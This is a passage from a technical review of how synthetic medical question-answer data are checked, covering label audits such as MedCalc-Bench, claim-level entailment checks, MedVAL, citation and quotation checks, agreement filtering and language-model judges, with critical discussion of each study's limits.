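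To measure each rule's contribution, the developers removed one at a time. Removing the numerical rule lowered precision the most, from 0.89 to 0.75, while removing the temporal rule lowered it only to 0.83. But recall also fell every time, which shouldn't be possible. A fact counts as supported only if it passes every rule, so with fewer rules the system should accept at least as many supported facts. The ranking of the rules is therefore doubtful, though it's plausible that the numerical rule matters most.

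### Choosing the values before writing the text

The surest way to stop a language model from miscopying a value is to have ordinary code insert it. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) uses this approach to produce German hospital discharge letters for testing software that removes personal details. For each letter, a program first draws the patient's attributes, sometimes more than 50. Gemini 3.7 Flash then writes the text. Its instructions give only the type and required grammar of each personal detail, so it writes placeholders where names, dates and other such details belong. The code then replaces the placeholders with the stored values.

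The model still made up some details. Of 1,150 letters, 40 had broken placeholders. A text search for stored values in the wrong places flagged 23 of the rest, and a second call to Gemini to find any other personal details flagged 75. Only seven letters were in both groups, so neither check could have replaced the other. All 75 of Gemini's flags were correct, but seven of the text search's flags were false alarms caused by patient names that matched other words in the letter.

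Gemini flagged 88 details, 47 of which were ages. Most of these ages were in letters for which the program hadn't planned one, so the generator had no placeholder for an age and invented one. In a comparison on 100 patient profiles, letting the model write the personal details itself raised the share of flagged letters from 9% to 21%.

A developer of question-answer pairs could do the same with doses. The code would choose a weight of 21 kg, calculate 315 mg and insert both numbers, which would rule out swapped digits. But the model would still write the rest of the sentence, which could include an instruction for the parent to repeat the dose every two hours. Lehmann and Werthebach check only personal details and state that clinical correctness was not their aim.

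*Patient-Zero* adds medical checks. It draws attributes such as age, sex, pregnancy and smoking from set distributions and rejects impossible combinations. A language model then writes the record in stages, from the patient's background to the symptoms and test results. After each stage, the rules described above and a GPT-4.1 verifier check the new section, and the model rewrites any section that fails. To measure what each part contributes, the developers generated 200 records with each version of the system and had GPT-4.1 score their medical consistency.

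| Version | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.86 |
| Checks only at the end | 92.26 |
| Without the fixed rules | 88.60 |
| Without controlled sampling of attributes | 86.26 |
| Without the GPT-4.1 verifier | 84.92 |
| Writing in stages, with none of these additions | 80.46 |

Checking at every stage worked better than checking once at the end, probably because an early mistake affects everything written after it. The verifier seems to matter most, but GPT-4.1 was both verifier and judge, and it is likely to rate highly the records it has already corrected. The table may therefore understate the value of the fixed rules. The verifier also makes mistakes. It flagged a patient's mention of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as a contradiction because the record listed no congenital valve disease, but aortic stenosis often develops later in life.

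Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, counted how many records each check removes. They generated lung cancer records from three codes chosen in advance: T for the tumor's size and local growth, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. Fixed rules turn these codes into a cancer stage. Each record had to pass three checks:

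- every required field is present and filled in;
- at least one term appears in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary;
- the stage follows the rules, so that M1, for example, always means stage IV.

Of 512 records from three models, the first check rejected 148, the second rejected another 24, and the third, which checks staging, rejected no more. About 117 of the records broke a staging rule, but all of them came from ClinicalCamel-70B and had already failed the first check. If a model filled in every field but got the stage wrong, the staging check would make most of the rejections. Every GPT-4o record passed all three checks.

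Adding research abstracts to the prompt raised the pass rate for Llama-3.3-70B's records from 87.5% to 100% but lowered it for ClinicalCamel's from 22.9% to 13.8%. None of the three checks compares the codes in a finished record with the ones the team requested, so a record that should say T2 but says T3 will pass if its stage fits T3.

Challa and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the records from each version of the pipeline and tested each one on 737 real lung cancer reports. None of the models did better than always guessing the most common code, whether their training data had been filtered or not. The team trained only one model per version, and the generated records were much more uniform than real reports, which could have hidden any benefit from filtering.

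### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Recomputation can also find errors in a dataset already in use. MedCalc-Bench is a public set of patient notes, each with a question asking for a medical score or measurement, such as the patient's kidney function. It covers 55 calculators and has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and Python scripts calculated the stored answers, or labels. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes a three-phase audit of this set.

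In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each test label along with the note, the extracted values and the formula, and could search the web for the correct scoring rule. It reviewed each label five times, and the team counted a label as a likely error only if the model rejected it at least four times. This process flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician examined seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

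Among the flagged labels, the team found the three types of failure described earlier: GPT-4 had extracted the wrong value, the script had applied the wrong scoring rule, or the note lacked the information needed to answer the question.

In the second phase, Gemini calculated the answers without access to the original labels. It used code for the arithmetic and could answer "unknown". The team again ran it five times and generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, which gave 887 new labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown". Together they make up 27.3% of the test set, and the true share could be higher because the other 160 questions produced no agreed answer. The two phases gave very similar rates, but both relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a scoring rule that it consistently misapplied would have distorted both.

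Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new labels 37 times (74%) and with the original ones 10 times (20%). The team picked these questions because the labels disagreed, so the 20% doesn't apply to the original labels in general. About a quarter of the new labels for these difficult questions were wrong too, which is a reason for caution about automatic correction. Only one physician answered each question, so some of the disagreements could be the physician's mistakes.

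The errors affected both testing and training. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower when the team graded them against the original labels than against the corrected ones. The team also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and the other with the corrected ones. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer and receives a reward when its answer matches the label.

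| Test | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| 887 test questions, graded with the new labels | 62.6 | 71.4 |

Before training, both copies scored 28% on the physicians' questions. On three related medical tests, the copy trained on the new labels scored only about one point higher than the other.

This controlled comparison, which Hosen's study of the study-abroad advisor lacked, is stronger evidence that accidental errors in training data harm a model. However, the likely error rate was high, at roughly a quarter of the labels. Some of the gain may also come from a single kind of correction, since the new labels reward the model for answering "unknown" when a note lacks the needed information and the original labels never do. The 50 questions probably include many such cases, because the team treated "unknown" against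 a number as the largest possible disagreement.

### How programs misread the text

All of these checks fail if the program reads a value incorrectly. Synonyms are a common cause. A drug can have a generic name, several brand names and an abbreviation, and a program that lacks one of them will report the drug as missing when the text uses that name. Loose matching can mistake one drug for another, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, because their names differ by only a few letters.

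Units cause similar trouble. A blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L is the same as 99 mg/dL, but a program that compares only the numbers will wrongly flag them as a mismatch. It will also accept 50 micrograms as a match for 50 mg, a thousandfold error. To check a syrup dose given in mL, the program also needs the syrup's strength. If 5 mL contains 120 mg, then "give 7.5 mL" is the correct 180 mg dose for the 12 kg toddler, although "180" appears nowhere in the answer.

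Rules that rely on single words have difficulty with negation. In "no fever, cough or chest pain", one "no" applies to all three symptoms. "Aspirin should not be stopped" contains "not" but means the patient should keep taking aspirin.

Language models handle varied wording better than fixed rules do, but they can also misread numbers. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about the vital signs of real patients. They presented the same measurements as a structured list, in a fixed sentence and in wording taken from patient notes. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-5, the newest model in the test, and UltraMedical, a small medical model.

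| Task | GPT-5, list (%) | GPT-5, notes (%) | UltraMedical, list (%) | UltraMedical, notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one value | 100 | 98.75 | 89.58 | 66.25 |
| Arithmetic | 97.33 | 93.5 | 66.67 | 42.67 |
| Finding when a value was highest, lowest or past a threshold | 86.67 | 72.22 | 27.23 | 18.85 |
| Counting the records that meet a condition | 78.61 | 62.19 | 31.34 | 15.42 |

Part of the drop on notes may come from errors in the test itself, since the researchers found mistakes in 4 of the 100 note-style texts they checked by hand. Even so, both models were best at finding a single value, which suggests using a language model only to extract the numbers and using code for the calculations and comparisons.

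Nguyen and colleagues changed one feature of the fixed sentence at a time in the counting task to find out what made the notes harder. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while punctuation and the order of the measurements hardly mattered. A developer can therefore make pairs easier to check by telling the generator to write out the name and unit of every value.

A medical model isn't necessarily better for this work. MediPhi, a medical version of Phi-3.5-mini, scored 22% on arithmetic with the structured list, while the original model scored 75.83%. The medical training doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original model ran in a mode that lets it reason at length before answering.

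When one extractor reads both the source and the pair, as in EMSDialog's concept checker, it can also misread both in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. Storing the parameters as structured data before generation avoids this, because the program then extracts values only from the pair.

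## Checking each claim against a source document

A checker has to compare a sentence such as "this medicine clears ear infections" with a text, which could be the medicine's leaflet, a guideline or a patient's record. Field-by-field comparison can't test the sentence because no stored value corresponds to it. Researchers usually check one claim at a time, since a single answer can contain both correct and false claims.

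### The four steps

Suppose the answer for the 12 kg toddler is "Give 180 mg, up to four times in 24 hours. It will also clear an ear infection."

1. A language model splits the answer into claims: the dose for a 12 kg child is 180 mg, the child can have up to four doses in 24 hours, and the medicine clears ear infections.
2. A program finds the passage that bears on each claim. If the developer generated the pair from the leaflet and kept it, there is nothing to search for. For a pair written from memory, the program has to search a collection of guidelines or papers.
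3. A verifier decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a decision about the pair.

The verifier tests for *entailment*. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is, and contradicts it if the claim must then be false. Otherwise, the passage doesn't address the claim. For a 12 kg child, the leaflet's 15 mg/kg entails a dose of 180 mg, although "180" appears nowhere in the leaflet. It contradicts a dose of 315 mg, and the leaflet doesn't address ear infections.

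The child's weight is in the question, so the splitting step has to include it in the claim. Without the weight, the leaflet does not entail "the dose is 180 mg".

### When splitting changes the meaning

*FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) made this method popular and tested it on biographies, where a sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" is already a complete claim. Medical answers are full of conditions, instructions and reassurance, and *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly such answers can be split into claims.

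One answer in their data says that doctors may refer the patient to a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon. Using the FActScore prompt, GPT-4o-mini extracted the claims "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first claim states the condition as a fact, and the second omits it. Similarly, "see a doctor first if the baby is under three months" could become "see a doctor first", and the verifier would reject a sound answer because of an extraction error.

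A splitter can also leave out claims, which then go unchecked. Huang and colleagues found this to be the main weakness of VeriScore, a later splitter that handles conditions better. Their own prompt, which describes each kind of bad split and includes eight medical examples, extracted up to three times as many valid claims as the existing methods.

### From verdicts to a decision

FActScore summarizes the verdicts as a support score:

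support score = supported claims / all claims

The toddler answer scores 2/3, or 67%. The average score over many answers is a reasonable way to compare generators, but an individual answer's score, like the consistency score for whole records, is a poor way to decide whether to keep a pair. A ten-claim answer with one wrong dose scores 90%, the same as a ten-claim answer with one true but unsupported warning. A safer rule is to reject a pair if the source contradicts any of its claims. A stricter rule rejects a pair if even one of its claims lacks support in the source.

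The choice between these rules greatly affects how many answers are kept. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called MedFact, which is unrelated to the test set of the same name described earlier. The language model Yi-Large-Turbo answered 1,321 Chinese health questions, and the team compared 7,409 claims from the answers with evidence from the web. The evidence fully supported 66.4% of the claims, partly supported 20.7% and contradicted only 1.0%. For the rest, it was inconclusive or irrelevant. Rejecting answers with a contradicted claim would remove at most 72 answers, or about 5%. The average answer had nearly two claims without full support, so the stricter rule would probably remove most of the dataset.

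The more claims a sound answer contains, the more likely the verifier is to reject it by mistake. If the verifier wrongly rejects a fraction f of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, a sound answer with n claims passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Claims in a sound answer | Passes if f = 5% | Passes if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

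If one rejected claim is enough to reject an answer, a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims would pass about 60% of sound ten-claim answers, assuming its mistakes are independent. To pass 95%, it could wrongly reject only about one sound claim in 200. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in certain answers, so a verifier with the 5% error rate would pass somewhat more than 60%. Wrong rejections also tilt the dataset toward short answers, which are more likely to lack a necessary warning.

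Verifiers can be wrong far more than 5% of the time. The most accurate model that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini, chose the right label for 71.0% of claims, compared with 88.9% for humans. A program that always answered "supported" would have scored 64.0%. The models often failed to recognize synonyms or to notice that the evidence supported only part of a claim. For example, one accepted a claim that meditation, yoga and deep breathing relieve stress, when the evidence mentioned only meditation. Newer models should do better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, but the cardiology-guideline audit from 2026 also found verifier mistakes among the rejected claims.

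### Training a verifier without physician labels

A verifier can learn from examples of text with and without errors, but having physicians label them is expensive. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method that avoids the need for these labels by having a language model create the errors. The verifier reads the whole output next to its input, rather than splitting it into claims, then lists the errors and assigns a risk grade.

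| Grade | Risk | What should happen to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite it |

To make the training data, GPT-4o takes a sound output for each input, either an expert's or its own, and writes a second version with a requested level of error δ. The levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which correspond to the four grades. GPT-4o then grades both versions, and the program measures how well its grades match the request. With a as the grade of the sound version and b as the grade of the altered one, on the same scale from 0 to 1, the match is

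M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The program keeps an example if M is at least 0.9, which allows some mismatch between the requested and graded risk. If the request was for a moderate error and GPT-4o graded the result as low risk, M is 0.96 and the example stays, but if the request was for a high-risk error, the same grade gives an M of 0.85 and the program drops it. The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and the team fine-tuned five models on GPT-4o's grades. Since GPT-4o both inserts the errors and grades them, the filter can't correct a misunderstanding that affects both steps.

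For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs over six tasks: 135 answers to medication questions, 120 summaries of patients' questions, 190 summaries of radiology reports, 190 plain-language versions of radiology findings, 120 Spanish translations of hospital notes and 85 notes written from consultations. Without telling the physicians, the team had requested errors in about three-quarters of the outputs, so serious faults were much more common than in ordinary generated data.

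The table gives each model's agreement with the physicians as an F1 score, averaged over the four grades.

| Model | All tasks, before training (%) | All tasks, after (%) | Medication questions, before (%) | Medication questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8 | 42.9 | 9.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 46.5 | 34.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4 | 54.0 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
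| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 69.5 |

The medication questions are the task closest to medical question-answer pairs, and GPT-4o's 69.5% on them is the best result on any of the six tasks. But the only input is the question, which is about ten tokens long, so the models had to rely on their own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with a source. The result is encouraging for pairs written from memory, but it isn't evidence that checking against a source works.

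A developer mostly needs to make a simpler decision, whether an output is safe (grades 1 and 2) or unsafe (grades 3 and 4). On this decision, training raised the average F1 from 66.2% to 82.8%. Nearly four-fifths of that gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which had flagged only 8.6% of the unsafe outputs before training. For GPT-4o, training lowered the false alarm rate from 13.9% to 9.4%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 83.5% to 79.2%. A developer who is mainly worried about missing dangerous pairs might prefer the untrained version.

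Aali and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with a single physician on the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded, and found that the model's F1 score was not more than 5 points lower than the physician's. On MEDEC, a separate test of medical error detection, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%, which suggests the model learned more than the style of the requested errors.

### Whether cited sources support the answer

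Developers sometimes ask the generator to cite its sources, which can reduce the need to search for a passage to check each claim against. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such citations are. Their program, SourceCheckup, generates medical questions, asks a model to answer them with references, splits each response into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support each statement.

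A test of seven models on 800 questions produced about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their own references. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

Those last two figures show that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the responses. If 30% of statements failed at random, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's were. Errors by the judge, GPT-4, also account for some of the failures. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88% of its verdicts. The models are now old, but a working link in a training answer still doesn't mean that the linked page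 supports the answer.

### Separating contradictions from gaps

FActScore's verifier outputs only "true" or "false", so it cannot record that a passage doesn't address a claim. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off heavy work after the removal of a wrist cyst. The search returned abstracts about a different hand operation and about military personnel. The verifier output "false" because the abstracts contained no such recommendation, but its absence there doesn't show that the claim is wrong.

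CHECK, a system described in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe et al., 2025), avoids this by having its verifier first decide whether it can deduce the claim from the database, and then separately decide whether it can deduce the opposite.

| | Database contradicts it | Database does not contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Database supports it | Judgment error | Fact |
| Database does not support it | Hallucination | Coverage gap |

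A judgment error means that either the verifier made a mistake or the database is inconsistent. "Hallucination" here covers only contradicted statements, which is a narrower meaning than in most of the literature.

The team had Llama-3.3-70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, such as who could take part and what the main outcome was. It answered all 1,500 questions three times, with a different input each time.

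| Input to the model | Fact (%) | Hallucination (%) | Coverage gap (%) | Judgment error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Full record from the trial registry | 78 | 3.6 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Structured summary of the record | 97 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 |

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues present this as a reduction in hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. The reduction came from giving the model the information it needed, not from detecting and removing errors. The verifier also used the summaries as its database, and the same Llama model wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers. If a summary contains the wrong dose, an answer that repeats it counts as a fact. The 0.3% therefore measures how closely the model followed the summaries, not how many errors remain.

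CHECK has a second test for coverage gaps. Five language models each assign probabilities to the tokens of an answer, and a classifier checks these probabilities for signs of uncertainty or disagreement between the models. On the trial data, the classifier had a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fact. But most of the facts came from answers written with a summary, and most of the hallucinations from answers written with only a title, so it may have learned partly to tell detailed answers from vague ones. Human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 19 of the 20 coverage gaps they checked, but these were the ten most and ten least suspicious answers, which should be the easiest to classify.

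### Requiring exact quotations

A stricter option is to make the generator quote the source text that supports each claim. Ordinary code can then confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and the verifier has only a sentence or two to read. Keeping the quotations with the question-answer pairs would also help later checkers who don't have the source.

In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 14 models to answer medical questions and give a short exact quotation after each claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and every model received the same retrieved guideline sections. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotations alone fully supported each claim. Where they supported only part of a claim, DeepSeek searched the retrieved sections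 for the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation (%) | Claims that the quotation fully supports (%) | Including claims supported elsewhere in the sections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

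Most models copied the source text accurately but quoted too little of it. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A filter that required the quotation to support the whole claim would reject more than 60% of this model's claims, although the guideline sections support most of them.

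When Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction to ask for a quotation that supports every point of the claim, Claude Opus 5's rate of full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 78.3% to 88.6%. Shorter claims should also help, since nearly every model did better on claims under 25 words than on claims of 35 or more.

The verifier, DeepSeek, seems to have been slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but considered four or five of its 30 "partially supported" claims fully supported. Another verifier, Grok 4.3, was stricter still. It found full support for 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's claims with an exact quotation, while DeepSeek found full support for 37.8%. Support rates from studies with different verifiers are therefore not directly comparable.

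### How harmless rewording lowers a score

Some checkers split both the source and the generated text into small items, then match each generated item to one in the source. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) did this for 24 published case reports. GPT-4.1 rewrote each report as a dialogue that works toward a diagnosis, and GPT-5.1 matched the items, using each item at most once.

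The dialogues kept the final diagnosis almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99, but precision was only 0.67 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.62 for findings in images. Wang and colleagues found that many of the unmatched items were extra explanation, or the same content divided more finely than in the report, so the low precision does not mean that all the unmatched content was invented. The reasoning scored 4.79 out of 5 for overall quality.

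For example, the leaflet has one item on frequency, a limit of four doses in 24 hours. Suppose the answer is "You can give it up to four times in 24 hours. Don't give a fifth dose in that time." Both sentences are correct and mean the same thing, but only one can match the leaflet's item, so precision is 50%. An entailment test against the whole leaflet would accept both.

A language model assigned the quality score after reading the matching results, and no clinician scored the dialogues, so the score doesn't prove that all the extra content was harmless. Some of the unmatched items may really have been unsupported claims.

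Scores based on similar wording are even less useful. Aali and colleagues compared several scores with physicians' risk grades on 190 radiology summaries. The correlation was 0.14 for BERTScore, 0.26 for ROUGE-L (which counts shared word sequences), and about 0.83 for GPT-4o after MedVAL training.

### Errors that a source check misses

The verifier can only check a claim against the passage it receives. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to find the guideline section from which each question came. A standard keyword search included the section in its top five results for 72.5% of questions. A language model that chose from short summaries of the sections found it for 91.9%, while returning about four sections per question. For the other 8%, a correct claim might look unsupported. A passage about the wrong patients can be worse, since a leaflet for adults could appear to contradict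 the correct dose for a toddler.

Even the right passage may be wrong or out of date. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the purpose, which includes being current. An entailment check answers only the second. A checker that uses the outdated leaflet from the earlier example will approve 180 mg and reject a pair that gives the current dose, 120 mg. Filtering on those results would make the dataset less accurate. Storing each source's edition and date at least lets a developer find and recheck the affected pairs when a guideline changes.

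The support score also ignores omissions, so an answer that leaves out the four-dose limit can still score 100%. A checker can look for omissions by testing whether the answer entails each fact in the leaflet, but someone first has to decide which facts a safe answer needs. MedVAL can catch some omissions because its verifier reads the whole source along with the output, but it can't do this for the medication questions, where the verifier has no source. Missing claims made up 14% of the errors that physicians marked in MedVAL's test set.

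## Using a second language model as judge

If a developer has no source for a question-answer pair, another language model, called a judge, can check the pair using its own medical knowledge. It is practical to have a judge check every pair in a large dataset, but the judge can have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model that wrote the pairs.

Suppose a generator, working without a source text, writes that a 21 kg child should take 180 mg of a fever medicine, when the right dose is 315 mg (15 mg/kg). The simplest check is to show the whole pair to a second model, the judge, and ask for a grade. A developer can also use several judges and reject the pair if a majority marks it wrong, or if any one judge does. In *agreement filtering*, the second model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a program keeps the pair only if the two answers match. A model that applies the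 15 mg/kg rule will answer 315 mg, so the program will discard the pair.

In agreement filtering, the second model never sees the generator's answer, so a fluent wrong answer can't influence its own. The method works best when the answer is a number or an option letter. With longer answers, the program has to distinguish differences that matter from those that don't. The second model probably won't write that the medicine clears ear infections, but it may also not mention cold remedies, and both models may leave out the four-dose limit.

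### Agreement filtering in VietMed-MCQ

*VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used agreement filtering to build a test set on traditional Vietnamese medicine. Llama-3.1-70B wrote multiple-choice questions from textbook passages, each with a marked answer and a supporting quotation. Qwen2.5-32B then received the question, the options and the passage, but not the marked answer, and chose an option. The program kept a question if Qwen's choice matched the marked answer and the quotation appeared in the passage.

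The program filtered out 269 of 3,459 candidate questions (7.78%). One medical expert and four students then reviewed 500 of the remaining 3,190. They accepted 94.2%, asked for minor revisions to 4.1%, and rejected or flagged 1.7%. Most problems were in the wording, and at most four of the 500 questions had a factual error.

These figures don't show how well the filter works, because nobody reviewed the 269 discarded questions. If all of them were faulty, the filter caught about 83% of the faulty questions. If they were faulty at the same rate as the questions that passed, it caught about 8%, which is no better than deleting the same number of questions at random.

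The reviewers also judged accuracy by traditional texts, not by current medical evidence. One question is about how to treat an enlarged scrotum in a baby, and the answer marked correct is to soak it in warm water and burn mugwort. The passage recommends this, so two models that follow the passage will agree on the answer, even though a doctor would want to rule out a hernia.

Qwen had the passage, so this was partly a check against the source. In a separate test, Huynh and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer the finished questions from memory, and it chose the marked answer only 64.58% of the time. Llama, which had written the questions, scored 63.95%. A filter that relied on Qwen's answers from memory would have discarded more than a third of the questions, and the human review suggests that nearly all of those were sound. The loss should be smaller for mainstream medicine, which models have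 learned better.

### Grading with a rubric

In *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model graded each question-answer pair instead of answering the question. GLM-4.5V-108B wrote multiple-choice questions about images in medical papers, using each image, its caption and the related text. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received the same material along with the question and the marked answer.

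The judge first applies seven pass-or-fail rules, such as that the question must have exactly one correct option and be clinically valid. It then awards points for qualities such as plausible wrong options, and deducts points for faults such as medical inaccuracy. The program calculates

S = (points awarded − points deducted) / maximum points

and keeps the question if S is at least 0.967. The six qualities suggested in the prompt are worth at most 17 points, so a question graded on those six fails if it loses a single point.

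Of 23,635 questions, only 732 (3.1%) failed a pass-or-fail rule. Another 9,816 scored too low to keep, which left 13,087. The judge is prompted to withhold points for any wording that could be even slightly better, so many of the low-scoring questions were probably medically sound. The share of questions a judge rejects is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate.

Five imaging specialists reviewed 15 questions the judge had accepted and found 14 acceptable (93%, Wilson interval 70% to 99%). The other had an image too poor to interpret. But three of the 14 scored only 2 out of 4 for medical correctness, so the standard for "acceptable" was fairly low.

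The team also checked 20 questions that had failed a pass-or-fail rule, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on 17. Clinicians reviewed seven of the 20 and agreed with the judge on all of them, and the researchers reviewed the other 13. In the three disagreements, the judge had flagged the patient's age, sex or history as unsupported, although the caption or text contained it. Ordinary code that compares stored fields would check such details better.

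Filtering only modestly improved models trained on the questions. Across six tests, it raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 54.72% to 55.85% and of a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.33% to 57.56%.

### Detecting false answers from memory

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much judges depend on having a source. They took 10,000 questions based on medical research abstracts and had Qwen2.5-14B write a plausible false answer to each. Three other models then tried to pick the true answer from each pair. A false answer counted as easy to detect if one model chose it, medium if two did, and hard if all three did.

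In the main test, a judge gets a question with one answer and decides whether the answer is false. The table gives the judges' F1 scores with and without the relevant source text.

| Judge | Easy, memory (%) | Medium, memory (%) | Hard, memory (%) | Easy, source (%) | Medium, source (%) | Hard, source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.3 | 60.3 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 85.4 | 76.1 |
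| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.3 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 93.5 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 74.7 | 59.6 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 71.8 |

GPT-4o's 62.5% on hard answers is a poor result, because a judge that flagged every answer as false would score 66.7% if half of the answers were false. GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% partly because it was one of the three models used to determine which answers were hard. Every judge in the table improved at every level of difficulty when given the source text.

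Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge caught only 54% of them.

Pandit and colleagues also let the judges answer "not sure". This raised GPT-4o's overall F1 from 73.7% to 79.5%, but GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 33.9% of the answers. If clinicians had to review the rest, they would still read about two-thirds of the answers.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models should do better, but they still seem to have trouble recalling medical guidelines. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models on difficult multi-turn questions, reports hallucination rates on guideline questions of 74.0% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode and 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. With web search, the rates fell to 48.8% and 29.2%. The test measures answering, not judging, and recognizing a wrong answer may be easier than writing a right one. Still, the size of the improvement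 is a good reason to let a judge look things up.

### Where judges and clinicians disagree

*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 real heart-clinic interviews with 50 generated by Qwen3-32B. Three experts and a model judge, DeepSeek-v2, scored the interviews out of 10 on four criteria: whether speakers kept to their roles, whether the interview followed the proper steps, coherence, and text quality. The table gives the range of average scores across these criteria.

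| Scored by | Real interviews | Synthetic interviews |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |
| Three experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |

The judge gave the two sets nearly the same scores, while the experts' scores for them differed by up to two points. Another model, GLM-4-9B, had scored the synthetic interviews earlier, and the program had revised the weak ones.

DeepSeek-v2 dates from 2024, and a newer judge might notice more. The experts may also have recognized the real conversations and favored them. In another test, experts and the judge scored synthetic interviews from six versions of the system, and their average scores differed by less than half a point in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the score for following the proper steps in a version where one model wrote both sides of the conversation. The experts gave it 6.28 and the judge gave it 8.84, so the judge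 missed a serious weakness.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) compared the reasons for verdicts as well as the verdicts. GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and a medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, judged whether answers to patients left out information needed for safety. The study tried several rubrics, from a three-point scale to a checklist written for each question.

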